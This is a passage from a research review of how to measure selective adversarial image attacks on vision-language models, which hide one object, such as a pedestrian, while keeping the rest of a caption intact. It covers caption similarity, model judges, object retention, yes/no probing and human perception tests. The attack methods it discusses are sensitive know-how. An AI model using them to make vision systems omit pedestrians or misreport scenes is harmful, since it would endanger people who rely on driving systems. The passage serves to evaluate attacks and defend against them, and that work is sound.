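Li and colleagues ran such a test on 29 sentence encoders. They took sentences that already had a paraphrase, converted each one into a graph of who does what to whom, changed one part of the graph, and generated a new sentence from the changed graph. For example, "The snake bites the tiger" became "The tiger bites the snake". An encoder failed if it scored the altered sentence as close to the original as the paraphrase was, or closer.

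| Change | Example | Failures across all encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Word replaced by its opposite | "big" becomes "small" | 31.0% |
| Negation added | "need" becomes "don't need" | 29.2% |
| Roles swapped | The snake and the tiger change places | 20.8% |
| Detail removed | The sentence no longer says who was bitten | 10.3% |
| Word replaced by a more general one | "snake" becomes "animal" | 8.7% |

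The failure rate for removed details is low, at 10.3%, but it could be quite different for ordinary omissions, such as a caption that leaves out a traffic light. Li and colleagues kept only altered sentences that a separate model had confidently judged to contradict the original, and leaving something out rarely causes a contradiction, so the 10.3% comes from unusual omissions. For example, "two cars waiting" is still true of two cars waiting at a red light.

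The results also depend on how much the paraphrases reword the original. On a combined accuracy score from 0 to 1, all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 0.90 when the paraphrases kept most of the original words and 0.69 when they reworded it more freely. An encoder that seems reliable on near-identical captions may do much worse if the VLM also rephrases its description.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examined this influence of wording more directly. It is a small, single-author audit of software that uses cosine similarity to check whether two instructions still mean the same thing. It tests instructions, not captions, and its main test has only 80 pairs. The measure is the probability that a pair with the same meaning scores higher than a pair with different meanings, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

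Frias first compared reversals that kept most of the original wording with faithful paraphrases. In 13 of 18 tests the probability was exactly 0, meaning every reversal scored higher than every paraphrase. One reversal, which changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

But this comparison makes encoders look worse than they are, because the reversals share far more words with the original than the faithful versions do. When Frias matched the shared wording, the probability ranged from 0.44 to 0.815, depending on the encoder and the task. The two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90 at telling complete reversals from paraphrases with equally similar wording. They represent some of the meaning, but in ordinary text a change in wording can easily outweigh a change in meaning.

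Frias also tested one encoder on particular kinds of change, using two sets of altered instructions. For changed quantities or units, the probability that a faithful rewrite scored higher than the altered instruction was only 0.16 in one set and 0.07 in the other. For deleted conditions, it was 0.48 and 0.47, about the same as guessing. These figures are rough because the sets contained only 5 and 10 faithful rewrites, but they suggest that a caption change from "two cars" to "one car" could easily go unnoticed.

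The most relevant cosine similarities come from actual image captions. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) introduces 1,776 pairs of captions that differ in one fact, such as an object's colour, the number of objects, or which of two objects is on the left. Each pair has a short, a medium and a long version. The same fact changes in all three, and only the amount of surrounding description differs.

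| Caption version | Median length in tokens | Share of tokens changed | Average cosine (all-mpnet-base-v2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 38% | 0.85 |
| Medium | 7 | 16% | 0.92 |
| Long | 25 | 9% | 0.97 |

These averages show that a single wrong fact lowers the score less in a longer caption, which makes it hard to choose a prompt. A short caption may never mention the traffic light, but losing it from a long caption might lower the cosine by only a few hundredths. The averages also combine 16 types of change, so they don't show whether a changed count lowers the score more than a changed colour.

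Negation gives similar results. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may" to "may very well" in a long sentence gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that the text encoders of image-text models represent negation, but their similarity scores don't reflect it. This weakness matters less for captions, because a VLM that no longer detects a traffic light will normally leave it out rather than write "no traffic light".

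These failures partly reflect what researchers mean by similarity. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that textual similarity is usually defined mainly by topic. Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025), in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, used USE to compare original captions with edited ones. One of their "close" edits changed a young girl in a pink dress entering a wooden cabin to a young boy in a blue shirt entering a brick house. That meaning of "close" suited their study of image editing, which needed prompts for similar scenes. In a test of background preservation, the same change would mean the model had got almost every detail wrong.

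Researchers could train an encoder to be sensitive to such differences. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) reports that this makes the encoder generalize less well in search. Someone who only wants to compare captions could accept that loss.

### One clean caption and four altered ones

In the street scene, the attacker wants to hide the pedestrian and keep everything else. The clean caption is "A pedestrian crosses in front of two cars waiting at a red light".

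The table gives four captions the VLM might produce for the adversarial image. Word overlap is the number of distinct words that appear in both captions, divided by the number that appear in either. Frias found that cosine scores tend to rise with word overlap.

| What changed | Adversarial caption | Word overlap with the clean caption | Background damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target omitted | "Two cars waiting at a red light" | 0.58 | No |
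| Target replaced by a related object | "A cyclist crosses in front of two cars waiting at a red light" | 0.85 | No, but the removal failed |
| Target and a background object lost | "Two cars waiting" | 0.25 | Yes |
| Target omitted, new object invented | "Two cars and a bus waiting at a red light" | 0.50 | Yes |

The first caption is the ideal result, but the cyclist caption will very probably have the highest cosine of the four because it changes only one word of the clean caption. It still reveals that someone is crossing, which is the same problem as "hen" and "bird" in the VIP experiments. The background is undamaged, so this caption belongs with failed removals, which researchers should count separately.

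Losing the traffic light is clear damage, and the caption without it will probably score lower than the ideal one because it has even less in common with the clean caption. But removing the pedestrian also lowers the score. As in the VIP study, a reader can't tell how much of the drop comes from the light without a score for the ideal caption. In a longer caption, the light's share of the drop would be even smaller. The faithful rewording with "red signal" and "two vehicles" has a word overlap of only 0.20, so it could score below the caption that leaves out the light.

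The bus also counts as damage, because the VLM now describes something that isn't in the street. Guesmi and Shafique specifically wanted to avoid inventions like this. The measure is likely to miss the addition because the rest of the caption is the same as the ideal one. The evidence for this is indirect, though, since Li and colleagues didn't test additions, and Delisle and Perona mostly tested captions in which one fact replaced another.

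Published tests also barely cover omissions, which are the most obvious sign of a damaged background. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) explains that a caption with an object missing is still true of the picture, "which is why no benchmark tests drops". This applies to tests that match captions to images, where a true caption can't serve as a wrong answer. *CompoSET* avoids omissions for the same reason. When it removes an object from a scene, the new caption states that there is "no" such object. Testing omissions for attacks on VLMs would require building a set of caption pairs in which one caption leaves out background objects that the other mentions.

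### Why the measure is still useful

Caption similarity evaluates the text that users and other software receive. An attack may change the encoder's features without changing the caption, or the language model may turn a small change in those features into a large error. Only a measure of the output accounts for both effects.

Comparing captions also works on closed models, because it requires only the captions. Shahgir and colleagues tested the strongest version of their attack on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, whose internals they couldn't access. The attack succeeded on 36.8%, 72.1% and 50.7% of image pairs, respectively. They scored the captions with a language model, but using sentence embeddings would have required no more access. Caption similarity is therefore one of the few practical ways to check preservation on models that the attacker didn't use.

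Sentence embeddings tolerate rewording better than counts of shared words do. Tavakolian and colleagues note that word-overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which come from machine translation and summarization, can penalize valid paraphrases. A sentence encoder can capture the relation between "car" and "vehicle". This method also takes little compute, and the same two captions always get the same score.

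Caption similarity is most convincing as a measure of large failures. If the clean caption describes a street and the adversarial one describes a snowy field, any of the encoders should give a low score. The measure can expose an attack that changes the whole scene, as PRM did on BLIP2-T5. A high score is much weaker evidence that the attack preserved every background object.

### Language models as judges

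A language model can compare two captions without first converting them to embeddings. The researcher gives it both captions and instructions, and it returns a score or an answer. *VLM-SubtleBench* (2026) compares generated captions with correct ones using both methods. It computes the cosine similarity between their embeddings from the sentence encoder paraphrase-MiniLM-L6-v2, and also asks GPT-4o for a yes-or-no answer on whether the captions match.

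The instructions determine what such a judge measures. Shahgir and colleagues' attack, published in November 2026, alters a picture so that VLMs describe a different, chosen picture. To score it, the researchers gave Qwen-3.8-27B the captions of the chosen picture and the adversarial picture and asked for a similarity from 0 to 1, counting 0.5 or more as a success. Their prompt gives most weight to the main subject and includes the heading "Ignore Fine-Grained Details". Under the prompt, a pair of captions should also score high if one has extra information that doesn't contradict the other.

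These rules suit a targeted attack. If the chosen picture shows a cat on a sofa, a caption about a cat on a blue sofa counts as a success because the colour doesn't matter.

The same rules would hide collateral damage if they were used to check the background. They would treat a traffic light that appears only in the clean caption, or a bus that appears only in the adversarial one, as extra information. The prompt's scale gives captions with the same subject but "missing details" a score between 0.5 and 0.7, which would still count as a success. The emphasis on the main subject could also lower the score of a perfect attack. If the pedestrian is the main subject of the clean caption, removing the pedestrian changes the subject, even though everything else remains.

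A different prompt can make the judge stricter. *Does Synthetic Layered Design Data Benefit Layered Design Decomposition?* (2026) instructed GPT-4.1 to accept harmless paraphrases when rating captions, but to penalize invented objects, wrong numbers and missing major content. These instructions are closer to what a background test needs, although "major" content might not include a small traffic light.

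For a selective attack, the prompt should name the target object and tell the judge to ignore it. It should then ask which other things in the clean caption are missing or different in the adversarial one, and which things are new. Unlike a single similarity score, separate answers would distinguish the lost light from the invented bus and let a researcher check each answer against the captions.

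Changing the judge can also change the result. Shahgir and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Terra score the same 36,000 caption pairs as Qwen. The two judges ranked the pairs similarly, with a correlation of 0.937 between their scores, but GPT's scores were 0.116 higher on average. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, this difference raised the attack's success rate in one comparison from 76.2% to 85.3% for identical captions. Readers therefore can't directly compare success rates from papers that use different judges, even if the prompt is the same.

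Evidence on whether model judges agree with people is mixed. In *RAWDet-7* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite compared pairs of object descriptions and scored overall similarity and matching details separately. Both scores correlated strongly with people's ratings. In *Towards Robust Evaluation of Visual Activity Recognition* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini judged descriptions of the activity in 100 images. Both accepted more descriptions as correct than people did, and the two models also differed from each other. That task involved single verbs and images, so it may not predict how well the same models compare captions.

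Omissions may be especially hard to validate because people disagree about them too. In *PoSh* (2025), which studies how to evaluate detailed image descriptions, student raters agreed less about omissions than about mistakes (0.41 against 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement). Expert ratings showed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.50 for omissions and 0.73 for mistakes. These raters had to decide what a description should include. Comparing two captions should be easier because the clean caption already lists what to look for. Researchers could test a judge by removing one known object from one caption in each pair and reporting how many of the removals it found.

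Even a perfect judge of captions can't detect the loss of a van that neither caption mentions. Also showing the judge the image could help, but it would have to be the clean image, because the adversarial one might mislead the judge too. However, a judge that compares the adversarial caption with the clean image will penalize the VLM for leaving out the van even if the VLM never mentioned it before the attack. To measure only the damage from the attack, the researcher would have to score the clean caption against the same image and compare the two results.

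## Counting which objects survive

The object retention rate is the share of the objects a model names for the clean image that it still names for the adversarial one. It is more direct than a similarity score for two captions, which is a single number and so can't show whether a particular object, such as a traffic light, survived.

Three papers on selective attacks use some version of this rate. Each uses a different method to find the objects in a caption, and only one checks for invented objects.

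### Matching words to labels

Daw and colleagues hand-picked 50 photographs from COCO, each with two foreground objects. Their HiPS attack tries to remove one object, the target, from the image's caption while keeping the other. It alters the image to move its CLIP embedding away from the target's label and towards the other object's label. ClipCap, a captioning model that feeds CLIP's embedding into the language model GPT-2, then describes the altered image.

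The researchers check a caption for an object in three steps:

1. They split the caption into words, drop punctuation and filler words, and make plurals singular.
2. They look for the object's label among the remaining words.
3. If the result is unclear, they compare the label with the caption's words using GloVe, which gives every word a fixed embedding. The cutoff for a match is a cosine of 0.7.

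An attack succeeds on an image if the caption has a match for the other object but not for the target. The table shows four versions of the attack. The last column is the average cosine similarity between each caption and a handwritten caption that leaves out the target.

| Attack | Target removed | Other object kept | Both | Caption similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiPS, one large step | 38% | 98% | 36% | 0.6907 |
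| HiPS, many small steps | 94% | 100% | 94% | 0.6901 |
| Only weakens the target | 90% | 78% | 72% | 0.6111 |
| Only strengthens the other object | 76% | 100% | 76% | 0.6790 |

The two HiPS versions have almost the same caption similarity, although one succeeds on 36% of images and the other on 94%. Because the handwritten captions already omit the target, removing it can't explain the better version's low score. Daw and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity isn't precise enough for differences this small. They also report that this type of attack often produced captions with grammatical errors. These errors may have lowered the better version's similarity as much as the unremoved targets lowered the other's.

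Results from a second variant of HiPS, which uses whole captions instead of labels, confirm the problem. This variant succeeded on 90% of images and had a similarity score of 0.7673. A baseline that only pulled the image towards the target-free caption succeeded on 66% but scored 0.7499, well above the score of the label-based attack that succeeded on 94%.

An attack can score high on retention without protecting the other object. The one-step attack kept that object in 98% of captions mainly because it changed so little, and most of those captions still named the target. The attack that only weakened the target, with no protection for the other object, still kept it in 78% of captions. The protection in HiPS therefore raised retention from 78% to 100%, on images with just one object to protect. Even the 100% is uncertain because it comes from only 50 images. A method that really kept 95%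 of such objects would still score 50 out of 50 about one time in 13.

The GloVe step makes it harder for a target to count as removed and easier for background to count as retained. For example, Daw and colleagues say their metric may treat "hills" and "mountains" as the same thing. A caption with mountains would then count as a failed removal if the hills were the target, which is sensible, but as perfect retention if they were background.

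Two-word labels cause a further difficulty. The researchers average the embeddings of the two words. If those embeddings are perpendicular and equal in length, their average has a cosine of 0.707 with each, just above the threshold. If the metric then compares this average with the caption's words one at a time, the word "light" alone could count as a traffic light, even in a caption about a sunlit field.

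The test also uses only the adversarial caption, so if ClipCap didn't mention the target before the attack, the metric would still count a successful removal. *One Object, Multiple Lies*, which presents a benchmark of 3,000 images for attacks that replace one object with another, reduces this risk by using only objects that appear in at least three of an image's five human captions. Checking the attacked model's caption of the clean image would be safer still, since a model may omit something that most people mention.

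### Listing objects with a language model

*ADVEDM* covers longer descriptions with more objects. Its removal attack finds the 20% of image patches that best match the target's name and pushes their embeddings towards those of blacked-out patches. Another loss term keeps the features of the remaining patches close to their original values.

The researchers attacked 1,000 COCO images on five VLMs, with a randomly chosen target in each and a budget of 8/255. GPT-3.5-turbo then listed the objects in the descriptions of the clean and adversarial images. If D is the list for the clean image and D′ the list for the adversarial one, retention is:

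|D ∩ D′| / |D|

The numerator is the number of objects on both lists. A language model can in principle match "car" with "vehicle" without a word-vector threshold, but the paper doesn't report how often GPT-3.5-turbo listed or matched objects incorrectly.

Averaged over the five models, the attack removed the target from 76.8% of descriptions and retained 66.7% of objects. Three earlier attacks removed the target about as often or more often (73.9% to 85.2%), but retained only 11.3% to 19.2% of objects. Those attacks push the whole image away from its original embedding or towards a different scene, so they are weak baselines for retention. A test on 100 images isolates the effect of protecting the background more clearly. Retention fell to about 35% without the part of the loss that does this.

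Caption similarity ranks the attacks in the same order as retention here because the differences between the attacks are large. It is much less reliable for comparing models. Under one of the earlier attacks, BLIP-2 had the lowest retention of the five VLMs (17.0%) but the highest caption similarity (0.426).

The paper reports no retention rates for VLMs that control cars and robot arms. These systems describe only what they need for a decision, so the researchers couldn't list all the objects before and after the attack. Their evidence of preservation is a similarity score between the outputs and a check that the system still produced a valid decision. A car could produce a valid decision without detecting a parked van.

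### Checking whether new objects are real

Guesmi and Shafique use a grammatical parser to extract noun phrases from the two captions. They convert the words to lower case and dictionary form, then compute retention with the same formula as *ADVEDM*.

GLIP, a model that draws boxes around whatever matches a phrase, searches the adversarial image for each object that appears only in the adversarial caption. If GLIP finds no match with a confidence above 0.3, the object counts as ungrounded. The hallucination rate is the number of ungrounded objects divided by the number of all objects in the adversarial caption.

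Checking whether new objects are really in the image is fairer than counting them all as errors. Once the pedestrian is hidden, the VLM's description might include a real van that it previously left out, and GLIP should detect that van. Guesmi and Shafique contrast their approach with CHAIR, a 2018 measure for captions that name objects absent from the image. They object that CHAIR relies on a fixed set of objects and coarse categories.

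The table gives retention followed by the hallucination rate for the paper's attack (BCR) and three others on ImageNet. "Masking" covers the target region directly in the image.

| Attack | Instruct-BLIP | BLIP2-T5 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.41, 0.59 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| PRM | 0.38, 0.62 | 0.31, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.66 |
| VIP | 0.57, 0.43 | 0.59, 0.41 | 0.62, 0.48 |
| BCR | 0.81, 0.19 | 0.83, 0.17 | 0.86, 0.14 |

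On Instruct-BLIP, BCR raises retention from VIP's 0.57 to 0.81 and cuts ungrounded objects from 0.43 to 0.19. Retention is also higher on COCO, at 0.77 to 0.82 for BCR and 0.42 to 0.48 for VIP. An improvement is plausible because BCR's loss includes a term that keeps the background's features close to their clean values, while VIP's loss has no such term.

In one example, VIP hid a person, and the caption then described an abstract painting and a fire hydrant. BCR hid the same person and kept the pigeons and the park bench. In an underwater scene, however, BCR made the caption describe the target as a sea urchin. The researchers accept this substitution because it suits the coral reef, but the caption still names an object that isn't in the picture.

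Noun phrases are a rough stand-in for objects. A parser would also extract "the background" and "the front" from many captions, and these can survive even if every real object is lost. Whole phrases can also fail to match after harmless rewording, such as a change from "a red light" to "a red traffic light". Guesmi and Shafique reduce phrases to their main noun for an extra version of the hallucination rate, but they don't describe doing this for retention.

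The GLIP check can also pass a failed removal, such as the change from "hen" to "bird" in the VIP experiments. The removal counts as a success because the word "hen" is gone. GLIP then detects the hen as a bird, so the check counts the bird as a real new object.

Detectors like GLIP can also be wrong about what an image contains. Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested three of them in *MissingBench-Verified*, using photographs from which an editor had removed one essential part of an object, such as a bicycle's handlebar. At their default settings, OWLv2 reported the missing part in 74.1% of the edited photographs and Grounding DINO in 89.2%. YOLOE usually missed the part even when it was present, finding it in only 16.6% of the unedited photographs. The test didn't include GLIP, and a missing handlebar is harder to judge than a missing fire hydrant. Still, a paper that relies on a detector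 should report how often the detector finds objects known to be present and how often it reports objects known to be absent.

Running GLIP on the clean image would remove one source of error, because the clean image has no perturbation that could disturb the detector. Its content is the same as the adversarial image's, since the adversarial changes don't add or remove anything in the scene.

### The target in the denominator

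*ADVEDM* describes its rate as the retention of objects other than the target, as do Guesmi and Shafique. But both printed formulas divide by the number of objects in the clean description, including the target. A successful removal from a description of n objects can therefore score at most (n − 1)/n, which is 2/3 for three objects.

In the street scene, the clean caption is "A pedestrian crosses in front of two cars waiting at a red light". Its objects are a pedestrian, cars and a light. The table matches only main nouns.

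| Adversarial caption | Printed formula | Without the target | Background damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two cars waiting at a red light" | 0.667 | 1 | No |
| "A pedestrian waiting at a red light" | 0.667 | 0.5 | Yes, the cars are missing |
| "One car waiting at a green light" | 0.667 | 1 | Yes, wrong number and colour |
| "Two cars and a bus waiting at a red light" | 0.667 | 1 | Yes, the bus is invented |
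| Same as the clean caption | 1 | 1 | No, but the attack failed |

The printed formula gives the same score to a perfect attack and to one that leaves the pedestrian in place but loses the cars. It gives the highest score to an attack that does nothing. Leaving the target out of both lists fixes the first problem, and reporting separately whether the target was removed addresses the second.

The 66.7% that *ADVEDM* reports equals the ceiling for three objects, but its removals may not have been perfect. The average probably includes failed attacks, which keep the target and so raise the score, and the paper doesn't report how many objects the descriptions named. The next table estimates the retention of non-target objects for three possible object counts. It assumes that every clean description named the target, that all of them named the same number of objects, and that failures count towards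 the average. The earlier attack is the one with the lowest retention, 11.3%.

| Objects in the clean description | Highest score for a successful removal | Non-target retention, *ADVEDM*'s removal attack | Non-target retention, earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7% | 88% | 10% |
| 5 | 80% | 78% | 10% |
| 10 | 90% | 72% | 11% |

On these assumptions, the published figure understates how well the attack preserves the background, and the gap between it and the earlier attack is larger than it looks. This doesn't affect the paper's second attack, which adds an object, because nothing has to disappear from the description and retention can reach 100%. The second attack's retention of 71.6% therefore doesn't show that adding an object does less damage than removing one.

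Under the printed formula, a successful removal loses at least one of the n objects in a caption, so BCR's average retention of 0.81 with 92% of targets removed is possible only if the clean captions of those images name about five objects on average. For LLaVA, with a retention of 0.86 and 98% removed, they would have to name about seven. These are minimums because they assume BCR lost nothing except the target. Captions of ImageNet photographs might contain that many noun phrases, especially if "background" and "front" count. The researchers' code may instead leave out the target, as their description suggests. The number of phrases per caption, or the retention code itself, would show which explanation is right.

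### Two rates that add up to 1

In the main results for BCR, retention and the hallucination rate add up to exactly 1.00 in 23 of the 24 combinations of attack, model and dataset. The exception is VIP on LLaVA with ImageNet, where 0.62 and 0.48 add up to 1.10.

The definitions don't require the two rates to add up to 1. Retention is a share of the objects in the clean caption, while the hallucination rate is a share of those in the adversarial caption. If the street caption loses the pedestrian and nothing else changes, retention is 0.667 and hallucination is 0, so they add up to 0.667. If the VLM also adds a bus that GLIP doesn't detect, hallucination rises to 0.333 and the sum is 1. More generally, the two rates for an image add up to 1 if both captions name the same number of objects and GLIP detects none of the new ones. The sum normally differs from 1 if an object is dropped without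 being replaced or if GLIP detects a new object, although these differences can cancel out when averaged across images.

The pattern doesn't appear in a separate test in the same paper, where the researchers switched off parts of BCR's loss on Instruct-BLIP and the sums range from 0.86 to 0.95. The best version in that test had a retention of 0.83 and a hallucination rate of 0.08, compared with 0.81 and 0.19 in the main results. The paper explains neither the constant sum nor the different hallucination rates, and several causes could produce the published numbers. Until someone recomputes retention and hallucination from the captions, it is safer not to treat them as two independent pieces of evidence for BCR.

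### Damage that retention misses

Even with the target left out of the count, "One car waiting at a green light" has perfect retention, because the rate only measures whether a car and a light are still there. It doesn't measure the number of cars, the colour of the light, or where the objects are. If the cars move from behind the crossing to on top of it, the list of objects stays the same.

For a driving system, a model that describes a red light as green may be worse than one that doesn't mention the light. A researcher could count facts as well as objects by listing "two cars", "red light" and "cars behind the crossing" as separate items and checking each one. A caption with three objects might contain six or seven such facts.

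Invented objects need their own rate, as in the BCR study. Daw and colleagues acknowledge that their metric ignores these objects. They say such objects were infrequent among their 50 images but could distort results on a larger set.

Retention can also fall without any damage, because a model may leave out things it can still recognize. Luo and colleagues asked five VLMs to list every visible part of an object in unedited photographs. When a part was present, the models left it out 10% to 14% of the time. An ordinary caption is far less complete, so a model may still recognize some of the objects that "disappear" from its caption after an attack.

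### Asking about each object

Direct questions can cover objects that neither caption mentions. The researcher lists the non-target objects in the clean image and asks the VLM about each one, for example "Is there a traffic light in the image?" The objects it confirms form the test list. The researcher then asks the same questions about the objects on the test list for the adversarial image, and retention is the share that the VLM still confirms.

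Zhang and colleagues asked each question in a new conversation so that one answer couldn't influence the next. A VLM that has just answered yes about a traffic light, for example, may be more likely to answer yes about a crossing.

Captions and questions can give very different results for the same attack. *One Object, Multiple Lies* tested attacks on Florence-2, a model that can write captions and draw boxes around objects. An attack computed to replace an object in captions succeeded in 93.5% of captions but 24.1% of object-detection outputs. The model could usually still detect the object that was missing from its caption. The experiment concerned target objects, but results for background objects could differ between tasks in the same way.

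Guesmi and Shafique include yes/no questions in their setup but don't report answers for individual objects. They concede that repeated questions about the hidden region may still reveal information about it.

Questions can also cover the details that retention misses. MME, a benchmark for VLMs, has separate sets of yes/no questions about existence, number, position and colour. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) explains that MME has two questions for each image and that one of its scores gives credit only when both answers are right. For the street scene, the pair could be "Are there two cars?" and "Are there three cars?" A model that always answers "yes" would get no credit on that score.

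### Why a "yes" can mislead

As in the VIP experiments, a "yes" can be a guess based on the surroundings. POPE, a widely used test from 2023, shows how strong this effect is. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) explain in *RePOPE* that the test asks about three present and three absent objects for each of 500 COCO images. The absent objects are either drawn at random, chosen from the most common objects in the dataset, or chosen from the objects that most often appear alongside those in the picture.

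The questions about present objects are the same in all three versions of the test, so only the choice of absent objects changes the result. Neuhaus and Hein report that InternVL2.5-26B wrongly confirmed 60 of 1,500 absent objects (4%) when they were chosen at random, 229 (15%) when they were common objects, and 361 (24%) when they fitted the scene. Non-target objects usually fit their scene too, so a "yes" about one is weaker evidence that it survived than it seems.

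The remedy is to ask about absent objects too. Suppose that after an attack the VLM confirms 95% of the non-target objects. If it also confirms 5% of plausible absent objects, it probably still recognizes the scene. But if it confirms 90% of them, it is answering "yes" to almost everything, and the 95% is very weak evidence that it recognizes the scene.

When half the objects asked about are present, 50% of the answers should be "yes." *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* uses the distance from 50% as a measure of bias. Multiple-choice questions reduce this bias. *Intervene-All-Paths* (2025) turns POPE's questions into choices between four objects, so the model can't simply answer "yes."

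Some researchers read the model's answer by comparing the scores it gives to the words "yes" and "no", rather than letting it write the answer. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, found that one version of this method fails badly on LLaVA 1.5. The model's vocabulary has separate entries for "yes" and "Yes", with and without a preceding space. In 9,000 questions, the model never produced either of the two entries that this version compared.

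POPE's set with plausible absent objects has 3,000 questions, half of them about objects that are present. On this set, the faulty method changed 924 of the model's 1,644 "no" answers to "yes", and 660 of the changed answers had been correct. The share of "yes" answers rose from 45.2% to 76.0%. POPE's main score, F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects the model confirms, fell from 82.21 to 76.08.

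The same mistake could make an attack look far more selective than it is. When LLaVA wrongly answered "No" about an object that was present, the faulty method changed the answer to "yes" about 81% of the time. If the same rate held for adversarial images, an attack that actually left 60% of background objects confirmed would appear to leave 92%.

Searching the written answer for "yes" or "no" isn't always reliable either. For InstructBLIP, one of the models in the VIP and BCR studies, the text that Jayakumar and Thilak decoded didn't begin with the answer. Their search picked up the wrong word and scored every answer as "yes". They recommend identifying the right vocabulary entries for each model. Papers should state their method for reading answers, but none of the six studies that Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed did.

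POPE also depends on COCO's labels. Neuhaus and Hein rechecked them and found that 9.3% of the objects labeled as present were absent and another 13.8% were ambiguous, such as a teddy bear labeled "bear". Some of the top-ranked models on POPE fell to near the bottom after the corrections. Wrong labels do less harm in an attack study, which compares a model with itself, but a false "yes" on the clean image still adds an absent object to the test list.

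### Newer tests of absence

POPE no longer separates good models well. Neuhaus and Hein report that many answer more than 90% of both kinds of question correctly, and they recommend adding DASH-B, which has a similar design with harder absent objects. BEAF, which Luo and colleagues describe, suits an attack study better. It pairs each image with a copy that has one object removed, and the score depends on how the model's answer changes between the two.

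*MissingBench-Verified* is harder because the missing item is a part the object normally has. It contains 452 edited photographs and their originals. Luo and colleagues asked nine VLMs released in 2026 whether the part was clearly visible, hard to see or not visible.

The models answered 94.2% to 99.8% of the questions about the original photographs correctly, but recognized that the part was missing in only 39.6% to 70.1% of the edited ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, while GPT-6.1 Sol reached 46.9% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 54.2%. Three people who didn't know which photographs had been edited got 97.6% right. Recent models therefore still often give wrong answers based on what they expect to see, at least for parts of objects. A missing traffic light should be easier to recognize, since a street without one is still normal.

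The answers also varied between runs. When the researchers repeated the questions at each model's default settings, the two runs agreed on whether the part was missing in 77.4% to 94.5% of cases, depending on the model. The overall rates changed by less than 4 percentage points, so an average over hundreds of objects can be fairly stable even when answers about individual objects change.

A "no" answer can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues adapted another method, PA-Attack, to replace one image's content with another's. At 16/255, the VLM answered that the original object was absent in 31% of images, but it named the new object as the main one in only about 0.5%. The attack had weakened the original content without replacing it with anything coherent. If a selective attack did this, the VLM's "no" answers about the target would look like a clean removal unless the researcher also asked about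 the rest of the scene.

### Current models as judges

Most of the models in these retention studies (ClipCap, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA 1.5) date from 2023 or earlier, and their retention rates may not hold for newer models with different encoders.

*ADVEDM* also tested its removal attack on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, which newer versions have since replaced. On 100 images, with a larger budget of 16/255, the attack removed 57.7% of targets and retained 70.0% of objects. Retention was higher than the 66.7% on open models, but this may be because failed attacks leave the target in place, which raises the count of retained objects. With five objects per description, both retention figures mean that just under 80% of non-target objects survived.

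A newer model can still help to evaluate an attack on an older one. Daw and colleagues planned to replace their word matching with a multimodal model and custom prompts. Several later studies use language models as judges, though mostly to score text:

- Nie and colleagues had a language model rate each replacement of one concept as successful (1), partial (0.5) or absent (0). The scale covers the target concept and says nothing about the rest of the scene.
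- *VisInject* (2026) uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro to rate how far the answer for the adversarial image departs from the clean one: not at all, slightly, substantially or completely. The judge must quote the passages that support its rating.
- Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol check each answer from Qwen3-VL separately. For the name of the main object, they accepted synonyms but not broader or narrower terms, so "bird" wouldn't count as "hen".

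The single scale in *VisInject* wouldn't work well for a selective attack, because the judge might call the change "slight" both when the pedestrian disappears cleanly and when the traffic light disappears instead. The quoted passages would at least let a reader tell the two cases apart. Separate questions like those Zhang and colleagues asked suit the task better. However, the researchers didn't compare GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts with human ones, so its error rate is unknown.

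An independent VLM could also list the non-target objects directly from the clean image, with their numbers, colours and positions, including small objects that the attacked model leaves out of its captions. People would need to check a sample of the list, since the results from Luo and colleagues suggest that even recent VLMs report things that would be expected in an image but aren't there. The attacked model would then answer questions about each listed object for both the clean and adversarial images.

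Asking the independent VLM to describe the adversarial image instead would test only whether a model the attacker didn't use can still interpret the image.

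## What human viewers notice

Retention rates and captions measure a model's output for an adversarial image. People have to be asked whether the image still looks the same to them, because SSIM and LPIPS only predict their answers. *RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, reports an average SSIM of 0.85 and LPIPS of 0.09 for its adversarial images with a budget of 8/255, but doesn't call the changes imperceptible, because a low LPIPS is evidence only of low measured distortion.

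### Comparing two images or judging one

In a side-by-side test, participants look for differences between the clean and adversarial images. In a single-image test, they see one image and decide whether someone has altered it.

In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) ran both kinds of test on 20 attacks against image classifiers. Some attacks added faint noise, while others added a visible patch or changed the whole picture with a filter. Computer science students filled in 1,526 questionnaires.

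| What participants saw | Adversarial images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The image beside its original | 75.9% | 5.2% |
| The image alone, after three clean examples from the same dataset | 62.2% | 12.5% |
| The image alone, with no examples | 67.9% | 23.7% |

Participants caught more adversarial images without examples than with them, and Liu and colleagues conclude from this that unfamiliar viewers aren't easier to fool. But false alarms also nearly doubled. The difference between the two columns falls from 70.7 points to 49.7 and then 44.2, so participants with less to compare against were worse at telling the two kinds of image apart and more suspicious of both.

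How often viewers notice an attack can depend heavily on whether they also see the original image. Participants flagged images with an Instagram-style colour filter 98.6% of the time when they saw the original alongside, but 33% to 39% of the time when they saw the filtered image alone. Testing a claim that an adversarial image looks the same as the clean one requires a side-by-side comparison. The single-image test suits cases where viewers see only the altered image, such as a friend looking at a posted photograph, but a photograph with a traffic light neatly erased could pass it.

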